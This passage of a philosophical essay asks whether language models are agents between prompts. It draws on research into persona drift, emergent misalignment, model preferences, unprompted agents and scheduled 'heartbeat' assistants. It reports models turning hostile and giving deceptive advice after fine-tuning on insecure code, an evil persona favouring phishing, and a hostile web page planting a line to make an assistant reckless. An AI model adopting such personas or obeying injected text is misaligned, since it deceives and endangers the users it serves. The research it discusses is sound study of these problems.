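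Training a model on one narrow task can bring out a very different character. After Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it expressed hostility to humans and gave deceptive advice on subjects unrelated to code, whereas models trained on secure code did not. Since the examples didn't cover those subjects, the weights must already have held most of what a malicious character would say about them. Afonin and colleagues (2025) and Ududec and colleagues (2026) produced similar shifts through conversation alone, without changing the weights, for example by filling the conversation with risky financial advice. Ududec and colleagues found it difficult to steer a model back afterwards.

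These results suggest that the answer depends on the model. A base model has no preferred character, so the prompt largely creates one. A trained assistant already has a default character, which even a bare greeting brings out. That default is only a strong tendency, and a user can move the model away from it through conversation.

### Where the character is between replies

Lu and colleagues followed Qwen through a long conversation that repeatedly prompted it to consider its own experience. Its activity drifted away from the assistant end of the axis, and it began to claim that it was conscious. When they stopped the drift at a set limit, the claims disappeared. Beckmann and Butlin call the character that emerged Aura, Chalmers's name for the entities some users believe they have discovered in their chats.

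Beckmann and Butlin then used the same conversation to test whether a character remains active while the user is speaking. They kept Qwen's activity near the assistant end of the axis while it generated replies, but not while it processed the user's messages. During those messages, its position on the axis was almost the same as in an uncorrected conversation. They suggest that while the model is reading, it uses this part of its activity to represent the user. A character can therefore be inactive while its model is busy, a distinction people rarely make when they ask whether "the AI" is idle.

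In a second experiment, they looked for what brings the character back. They took a conversation in which Qwen had become Aura and edited its cache, shifting the stored activity for the model's own past replies by about 15 per cent in layers 32 to 47. They did not change the text. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited model called itself a "language model" every time. On 12 further questions, another language model scored the answers from 0 for the assistant to 9 for Aura. The edit lowered the average score from 5.5 to 2.1.

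Between replies, the character seems to last as a stored record that the next reply draws on. If someone altered that record, a different character would give the next reply. Beckmann and Butlin find it more promising to say that the character persists because the model is poised to return to it than to say that it exists only while the model speaks for it. This is the same dispute between occurrent and dispositional accounts, applied to the character instead of the model. Their experiments can't settle it, and they describe the results as preliminary because both come from one model.

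### Preferences across prompts

If idle weights have goals, some preferences should stay the same whatever the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), examined models' choices across many scenarios to see whether their stated preferences fit a utility function. Such a function, u, gives every outcome a number so that, for any outcomes A and B:

The model prefers A to B if and only if u(A) > u(B).

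No utility function could describe a model that chose coffee over tea, tea over water and water over coffee, because coffee would need a higher value than itself. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models appear to have increasingly coherent preferences. No prompt had listed these preferences, which suggests that the models already had them.

But the preferences might belong to the default character and not to the weights. Gilg and colleagues (2026) found a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how much the model favours a task. For the default assistant, the reading was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When the model took on an evil character, the same direction gave a high reading for phishing. The weights apparently contain one mechanism for ranking tasks that different characters share, but the ranking changes with the character.

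Not every instruction to play a part changes the model so deeply. Berczi and Kim (2026) found that an assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refuses harmful requests, whereas a model that has taken on the character more thoroughly does not. Sturgeon and colleagues (2026) found that a model can convincingly play a historical figure while its internal representation of what is true stays largely the same. These findings count to some extent against the idea of role play all the way down. Under a shallow role, the assistant and its preferences often remain, even if the assistant is itself a character.

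Perrier and Bennett doubt that any of this amounts to a stable identity. In *Agent Identity Evals* (2025), they argue that an agent must be distinguishable from its environment, and that systems built on language models inherit features that make this difficult. The model keeps no state of its own between runs, its outputs are drawn at random, and a small change of wording can produce an inconsistent answer. The descriptions of the agent and its surroundings also both reach the model as text.

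A scaffold with a good memory partly makes up for the missing state. The point about text is harder to answer. A person's character and surroundings are at least separate at first, but a line in the company's instructions that makes the assistant cautious enters the model by the same route as a web page it opens, and a hostile page may contain a line meant to make it reckless.

Sensitivity to wording also limits what *Utility Engineering* can show about an idle model. If a model ranked outcomes differently under two phrasings, each ranking could be coherent, yet neither would belong to the weights. Some variation is compatible with having preferences, since people also answer differently when survey questions are reworded. To find preferences that belong to the weights, a researcher would have to vary the wording and the character together and keep only the preferences that stayed the same.

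### One set of weights on both sides of a sale

Suppose a man is selling a van and a woman wants to buy it. Each uses an assistant, and both assistants run on the same weights. He has told his to get the highest price it can, and she has told hers to get the lowest. The seller's assistant opens at £9,000 and the buyer's offers £6,000. The assistants exchange messages all weekend, and each is idle while it waits for the other.

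The desire for a high price can't belong to the weights, or they would want a low price too. If the owners had swapped instructions on Friday, the negotiation would have gone much the same way with the roles reversed. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* similarly observes that an instruction to play a villain immediately inverts a model's quasi-beliefs, and infers that these are less a psychological state than a prediction tied to its context.

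Instructing one assistant to bargain for a seller and another to bargain for a buyer doesn't necessarily create two agents. A barrister is the same agent before and after she learns which side of a case she will argue. In every case, she wants to do the job well and refuses to forge documents. Trained assistants may have comparable dispositions. If the seller has told his assistant that the engine is failing, it might bargain hard for him but still decline to tell the buyer that the engine is sound. The buyer's assistant might decline to invent a rival offer. These refusals would persist if the assistants swapped instructions. A base model has no such settled reluctance, and it would probably continue a swindle if the messages so far read like the start of a story about one.

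A standing goal explains something only if it sometimes makes a system depart from its instructions or fill in what they left out. Declining to lie about the engine does the first, and asking the seller, unprompted, for the lowest price he would accept does the second. It is too easy to credit both assistants with a single standing goal of doing whatever their users ask, which each instruction merely triggers, because a calculator would then have the standing goal of adding whatever numbers somebody enters.

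According to *Where is the Mind?*, Goldstein and Lederman (2025) hold roughly that each instance of a language model tends to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that the prompt gives it particular goals. In the van sale, the price each assistant aims for and the person it serves come from the prompt, while its helpfulness, and its honesty so far as it goes, come from the weights. Beckmann and Butlin object that this description misses characters like Aura, whose desires differ from the assistant's although no user has asked for them. A trained assistant therefore keeps a set of tendencies that usually hold but that enough pressure can overturn.

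Someone who thinks AI is a tool will see two people using the same product and attribute its built-in scruples to its maker. On the dispositional view, if running models act, the loaded weights of a trained assistant are like the barrister before she has a client, so the instructions set an existing agent to work. The case is weaker for a base model, which can generate characters that act but has little character of its own to exercise. On a strict occurrent view, an agent exists only while one of the assistants is composing a message, so each message creates one. For those who think agency depends on how a system is described, the seller can usefully predict his assistant's behavior by treating a high price as its goal, while an engineer can describe both assistants as one fixed function with different inputs.

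Chalmers would count two quasi-agents, one for each conversation. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously a view on which there is only one mind, the helpful assistant, wherever a machine runs those weights in that character. On that view, the same mind is on both sides of the weekend's haggling. They illustrate it with the television series *Pantheon*, in which an engineer's captors run many copies of his uploaded mind at once, none aware of the others. Beckmann and Butlin accept that such a mind would be alien, and admit that the lack of any memory or intention linking its separate conversations is a serious disadvantage of the view.

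Suppose that on Saturday night, while both assistants are idle, somebody deletes the seller's conversation and every record of his instructions. His assistant then no longer has the aim of getting a high price for the van, even though its weights are intact. If they instead keep the conversation but replace the weights with a base model's, the assistant may well still try to get a high price in Sunday's messages, but it may no longer be reluctant to lie about the engine.

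## Whether needing a prompt rules out agency

Neither assistant in the van sale would have written a word without its owner's instructions. Many people would take this as proof that neither is an agent, because an agent starts things and a language model does nothing until something starts it. Even Harari's imagined knife, which can decide whether to cut salad or murder someone, would stay in the drawer until somebody took it out. The objection applies equally to a model in the middle of a reply, since the reply also began with somebody else's message. But it is easier to see with an idle model, which will stay idle indefinitely if nothing calls it, whereas a sleeping woman will get up in the morning and find something to do.

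### Whose problem it is

The linguist Derek Bickerton made a similar point in *Language and Human Behavior*. He wrote that animals and people solve their own problems, but nothing is a problem for a computer, which "just sits there and waits for me to give it my problems." In *The Primacy of the Prompt*, Saint-Andre (2023) thinks this is why language models have a prompt. He says ChatGPT never comes to him to discuss something it has been thinking about. He concludes that nothing is salient for it, and he finds such systems boring.

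Bickerton's remark combines two claims, that a computer works on somebody else's problems and that it does nothing until it receives one. Either could be true without the other. A tax adviser may wait for clients to bring her their problems, but she is still an agent. A cellar pump switches itself on whenever the water rises, but flooding isn't a problem for the pump.

The claim about whose problems a computer works on is part of the tool view, and if it is right, it applies equally to a model that never stops running. Bickerton based it on the idea that a computer doesn't interact with the world, which is hard to say of an assistant that sends email and buys tickets. Only the claim about waiting concerns prompts, and assessing it requires an account of what counts as starting something.

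### Two accounts of starting an action

Philosophers widely agree that agents initiate their actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two accounts of what this involves.

On the causal account, part of the standard theory that Davidson and Mele defend, an agent initiates an action when her own desires, beliefs or intentions cause it. If a woman rings her brother because she intends to, she has initiated the call. Critics object that this account leaves the agent out, because her mental states seem to cause the action without her. Mele replies that a human agent is simply a human being who acts.

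Carl Ginet, Timothy O'Connor and E. J. Lowe hold that agency comes from a power to begin things that such causal accounts cannot explain. Reasons and intentions can influence what an agent does, sometimes decisively, but she can also start something for no reason and without having intended to. Some philosophers in this group say that the agent herself causes the action, and that this cannot be analysed as causation by events inside her. Others appeal to uncaused acts of will.

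A reply to a prompt can satisfy the causal account. Suppose a user asks her assistant to list the trains to Lyon. While checking her calendar, it finds that she has reserved a hotel for the wrong night, and it writes to the hotel. She started the run but didn't ask for that email. On the causal account, the assistant initiated the email if it had something that worked as a belief about the clash and something that worked as an aim to fix it, and these caused the email in the right way. Whether running models have such states is disputed, but the fact that she started the run doesn't help settle it.

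The same reply seems to fail the other test, which requires a separate power to begin an action. The weights, the input and the random draw together determine what a model writes, apart from small variations in the arithmetic, so such a power would have nothing to do. The draw can't supply the power, because it comes from a random number generator. An opponent can ask whether people are any different, since brain events and chance may together determine what a person does. Defenders of the power often cite what choosing feels like as evidence that people have it, but they can't use that feeling to check whether a model does.

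Even for O'Connor and Lowe, though, needing a prompt doesn't itself rule out agency. A language model that ran day and night would still produce each token from its weights, the earlier text and a random draw. A being could also have the power to begin its own actions but need an outside trigger to use it. In many legal systems, for example, a civil judge has to wait for somebody to sue. If anyone has an irreducible power to begin their own actions, the judge can exercise it when she gives judgment.

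### Outside causes of human action

A man passes the salt because his neighbour asks for it, and a firefighter runs to the engine because a bell rings. If an outside cause made an action somebody else's, people would perform very few actions of their own. The causal account still counts both as the person's own actions. The request for salt works only through what the man wants and believes, and it might have no effect on someone less polite.

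Acting on a desire may not be enough for agency if somebody else has only just put the desire there. If a hypnotist gives a man an overwhelming desire to open the window when a bell rings, that desire causes him to open it, but many people would hesitate to say that he initiated the action. A man who opens the window because someone asks him to is acting on a wish to be obliging that he already had and that other considerations could outweigh. A trained assistant is more like the man who is asked, because it has a settled tendency to help and to refuse certain requests, while a base model that receives both its character and its goal in the same prompt is more like the man under hypnosis.

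The objector can point out that people do things nobody has asked for. A woman alone in a room on a free afternoon will hum, tidy up or plan a holiday. But she still has input, because she sees the dust, gets hungry and remembers last summer. A model between requests has none, so the comparison is unfair. It would be fairer to give the model input that asks for nothing in particular and see what it does.

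### An almost empty input

A chat model receives each message inside a template. One marker opens the user's turn, and another follows the user's words to close that turn and open the assistant's. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3 only the opening marker. The models generate whatever is likely to come next, so they wrote the user's message themselves. In the paper's example, the message is a question about what material to use for building a nest. Xu and colleagues then closed the user's turn and had the same model answer.

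Xu and colleagues wanted cheap training data, and repeating the procedure gave them 4 million requests with answers. On a server with four Nvidia A100 chips, the smaller model wrote 3 million requests in about an hour and a half, though answering them took 50 hours. They used a model to sort the larger model's requests, and over half were requests for information. Creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics were the next most common categories. This mix is roughly what human users ask for.

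Xu and colleagues report that the method works even if a model's training scored only its answers, not its predictions of what users would write. They suggest that such a model retains an implicit memory of typical requests, but they didn't test this.

The experiment counts slightly against Bickerton, because the models produced text without anyone giving them a problem. It also shows that a chat model's habit of stopping for the user depends partly on the software around it. To make longer conversations, Xu and colleagues added the marker for the user's turn after each answer, and the model then wrote both sides. (The smaller one occasionally forgot that it was playing the user.)

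The models' output, however, fits Bickerton's view rather well. With no problem to work on, a model invented one for an imaginary user. The text is best understood as a prediction of what people ask, and it gives little sign that the model had set out to do anything. The input also wasn't quite empty, because it contained a marker indicating that a user was about to speak, and a well-trained predictor should follow that marker with a request.

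### Ten cycles without a task

Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, gave models more freedom in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* He ran six models three times each, for ten cycles a run. The six were the two Claude models, GPT-5, OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each could store notes between cycles and write to a human operator, who usually wrote only in reply. The text that ended one cycle became a private note for the next.

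In seven of the 18 runs, the model gave itself a project. One run of o3 took up ant colonies and proposed an algorithm in which simulated ants leave a "negative pheromone" on bad routes. It then wrote a program it could not run and found four bugs by working through the steps. In four other runs, the model experimented on itself. Gemini predicted that it would start its ninth cycle with a message to the operator, but it started by reading its own notes. In the remaining seven, the model philosophized about its own nature, in one case starting from the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks are replaced. GPT-5 and o3 did projects in every run, Claude Opus did philosophy in every run, and Grok did each of the three once.

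If some state of o3 counted as an intention to study ants, which nobody had mentioned, the causal account implies that o3 initiated the study. But the instructions required each model to find something to do, stating that it "must proactively choose what to explore". o3 was like a student who is assigned an essay and chooses only its subject. The operator's answers also shaped some runs. When Gemini asked about its purpose, the operator said the point was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate.

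The consistency between runs is weaker evidence of settled interests than it looks, because Szeider set the models' output randomness low or to zero, which tends to make repeated runs alike. Low randomness can't fully explain the consistency, though, since Grok varied most with its randomness at zero. Szeider thinks training on human writing is the most plausible explanation of the patterns, and he does not claim that the models were self-aware. He also notes that ten cycles may be too few to show how such behaviour develops.

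In both experiments, a person started the computation. Xu and colleagues' software sent the opening marker, and Szeider's software called the model again after every cycle. So neither experiment shows a model starting to act without a trigger, and no experiment could, because a model computes only when something calls it.

Being started by something else can't by itself rule out agency. Nobody starts her own life, yet a woman who opens a bakery has still started something. The objector therefore has to argue that the need for repeated restarts matters, since a person keeps going once she exists but a model needs a new trigger for every run.

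### Clocks, events and notes

In many current systems, software prompts the model without anyone sending a message. The documentation for OpenClaw, a program that runs a personal assistant, describes a "heartbeat" that calls the model every 30 minutes by default, or every hour for some owners who connect through an Anthropic login. The software sends fixed instructions, as though the user had written them, to read a checklist, follow it strictly, leave old tasks from earlier chats alone and reply with a short code if nothing needs attention. It discards a reply that contains only the code.

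If an urgent email has arrived, however, the assistant can message its owner about it. The documentation also describes an occasional daytime message asking whether the owner needs anything. Such a message is fairly close to the visit that Saint-Andre said ChatGPT never makes, although the assistant's instructions prompt it. He could reply that the urgent email is still the owner's problem, but he would then be relying on Bickerton's claim about whose problems they are, and no longer on the claim that the computer waits for someone to bring them.

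Events can also start a run, as when a finished background task triggers OpenClaw's heartbeat early. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar feature that triggers an instruction only when the session is idle and a set interval has passed. In its example, an agent checks a software deployment every ten minutes and reports any meaningful changes.

The assistant may write some of the text that starts a run. An owner can ask OpenClaw's assistant to edit its own checklist, or to replace the list whenever it goes out of date. Suppose that on Monday the assistant adds a line about checking a flight for gate changes every two hours, and on Tuesday the software calls the model with that line. If the line expressed an intention, the causal account can trace Tuesday's checks back to the assistant's own state on Monday. People also start things this way when they act on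 a diary entry they have forgotten writing.

The owner and the software still control whether the heartbeat runs. OpenClaw skips it outside the hours the owner has allowed, when no task on the checklist is due, or when the checklist is empty. If the checklist file is missing, however, the heartbeat runs and the model decides what to do, so deleting the file leaves the assistant more discretion than clearing it.

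These systems show that a model can need a prompt without needing a person to send it. They don't show that the model starts itself, because it receives a heartbeat as another user message. Under Floridi and Sanders's method, the assistant starts by itself only at the level of description its owner uses.

### Sixteen minutes a day

Suppose such an assistant needs 20 seconds to work through its checklist, and its owner is away and sends nothing. The share of the time that it spends running is:

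20 seconds ÷ 1,800 seconds = 1/90, or about 1.1%

Over a day, that makes 48 runs and 16 minutes. There might be an agent for those 16 minutes, all day or never. People who think running models are only tools will choose "never". On a dispositional account, if the running assistant is an agent, it is one all day, because it keeps its capacities between runs. The strict occurrent account allows it 16 minutes at most, and the total depends on a setting:

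| Interval between runs | Runs a day | Time running, at 20 seconds each | Share of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 24 | 8 minutes | 0.6% |
| 30 minutes | 48 | 16 minutes | 1.1% |
| 10 minutes | 144 | 48 minutes | 3.3% |

To save money, an owner might run the assistant every hour instead of every ten minutes. On the strict account, this would cut the agent's existence from 48 minutes a day to eight, although the assistant would handle each email exactly as before. The figures are a reasonable measure of how much the assistant does, but it can still be an agent between runs, just as a shop is still a shop after closing time.

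Even 16 minutes may be an overestimate. If the assistant spends five of its 20 seconds waiting for the mail server, its model computes for only 15 seconds in every half hour, or about 0.8 per cent of the time. At the speed that Luo and colleagues measured for a small model, 15 seconds would yield roughly 2,200 tokens. The model may also pause, however briefly, between tokens while the software prepares the next pass. A theorist who excludes the wait for the mail server needs a reason to include those pauses.

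The difficulty also affects attempts to count agents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes ways of tracking how much AI companies rely on AI to develop AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports Anthropic's disclosure that, as of August, around 30,000 agents were at work on its most-used internal platform at any given time. An agent waiting for a long test to finish is at work in the ordinary sense, even though its model is idle. If the 30,000 includes such agents, a strict occurrent account would count only those whose models were running, giving a smaller number that changed from one millisecond to the next. An engineer allocating chips might want that number, but someone supervising the agents would also need to know about those that were about to act.

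The same disclosure shows how much a system can do after one prompt. Anthropic rates Claude as "leading" 26 per cent of its research and development work. Raj explains that this means Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Someone who asks such a system to find out why a training run failed has started the investigation, but it would be a stretch to say that she has also started each search and test within it, most of which she may never hear about.

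### A very slow email

A large model on an old machine might need 20 seconds for each token. If its owner lets it produce only one token every half hour, to keep the machine from overheating, the model also computes for 16 minutes a day. In that time it writes 48 tokens, enough for a short email. Most people who accept that models act would say it spent the day writing an email. The small model in Luo and colleagues' tests could produce 48 tokens in about a third of a second.

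The slow model and the assistant with the checklist spend the same share of the day computing, with runs and pauses of the same length. So the share of time spent computing can't determine whether there is an agent during the pauses. The two systems differ in how their runs are connected. Each run of the slow model continues an unfinished email and can use stored results from earlier runs, whereas the assistant may finish everything on its list in each run.

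A strict theorist can treat the pauses in the email like the pianist's rests, which makes the slow writer an agent all day. She then has to decide whether looking after an inbox is also a single action. A night watchman who walks round a warehouse every half hour is guarding it all night, including between rounds. If the assistant's 48 runs similarly make up one day-long action, the strict account agrees with the dispositional one that the assistant is an agent all day. If they don't, there must be some difference that makes writing the email one action and looking after the inbox 48. That difference is unlikely to be in what the chip does during the pauses, since neither model is computing then.

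Basing a moderate occurrent account on guidance helps determine how long a gap is too long, because the acceptable length depends on how quickly things can go wrong. A driver is still guiding the car when he blinks, but not if he closes his eyes for several seconds on a motorway. Similarly, an assistant that checks every half hour can guide a visa application all day, but it can't guide the sale of shares whose price is collapsing. The gaps between tokens are usually too short to matter in either case.

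If a broker's software calls the assistant whenever the price falls by 2 per cent, the whole system might count as guiding the sale after all, like the system that watched the greenhouse. But whether the assistant is guiding a particular thing doesn't settle whether it is an agent, just as it didn't for the driver who fell asleep.

On Barandiaran and colleagues' account of agency, the length of the gaps between prompts makes no difference. An assistant that edits its own checklist may come closer to interactional asymmetry, but it still doesn't maintain itself, so it wouldn't be an agent even if the model ran continuously and never needed another prompt.
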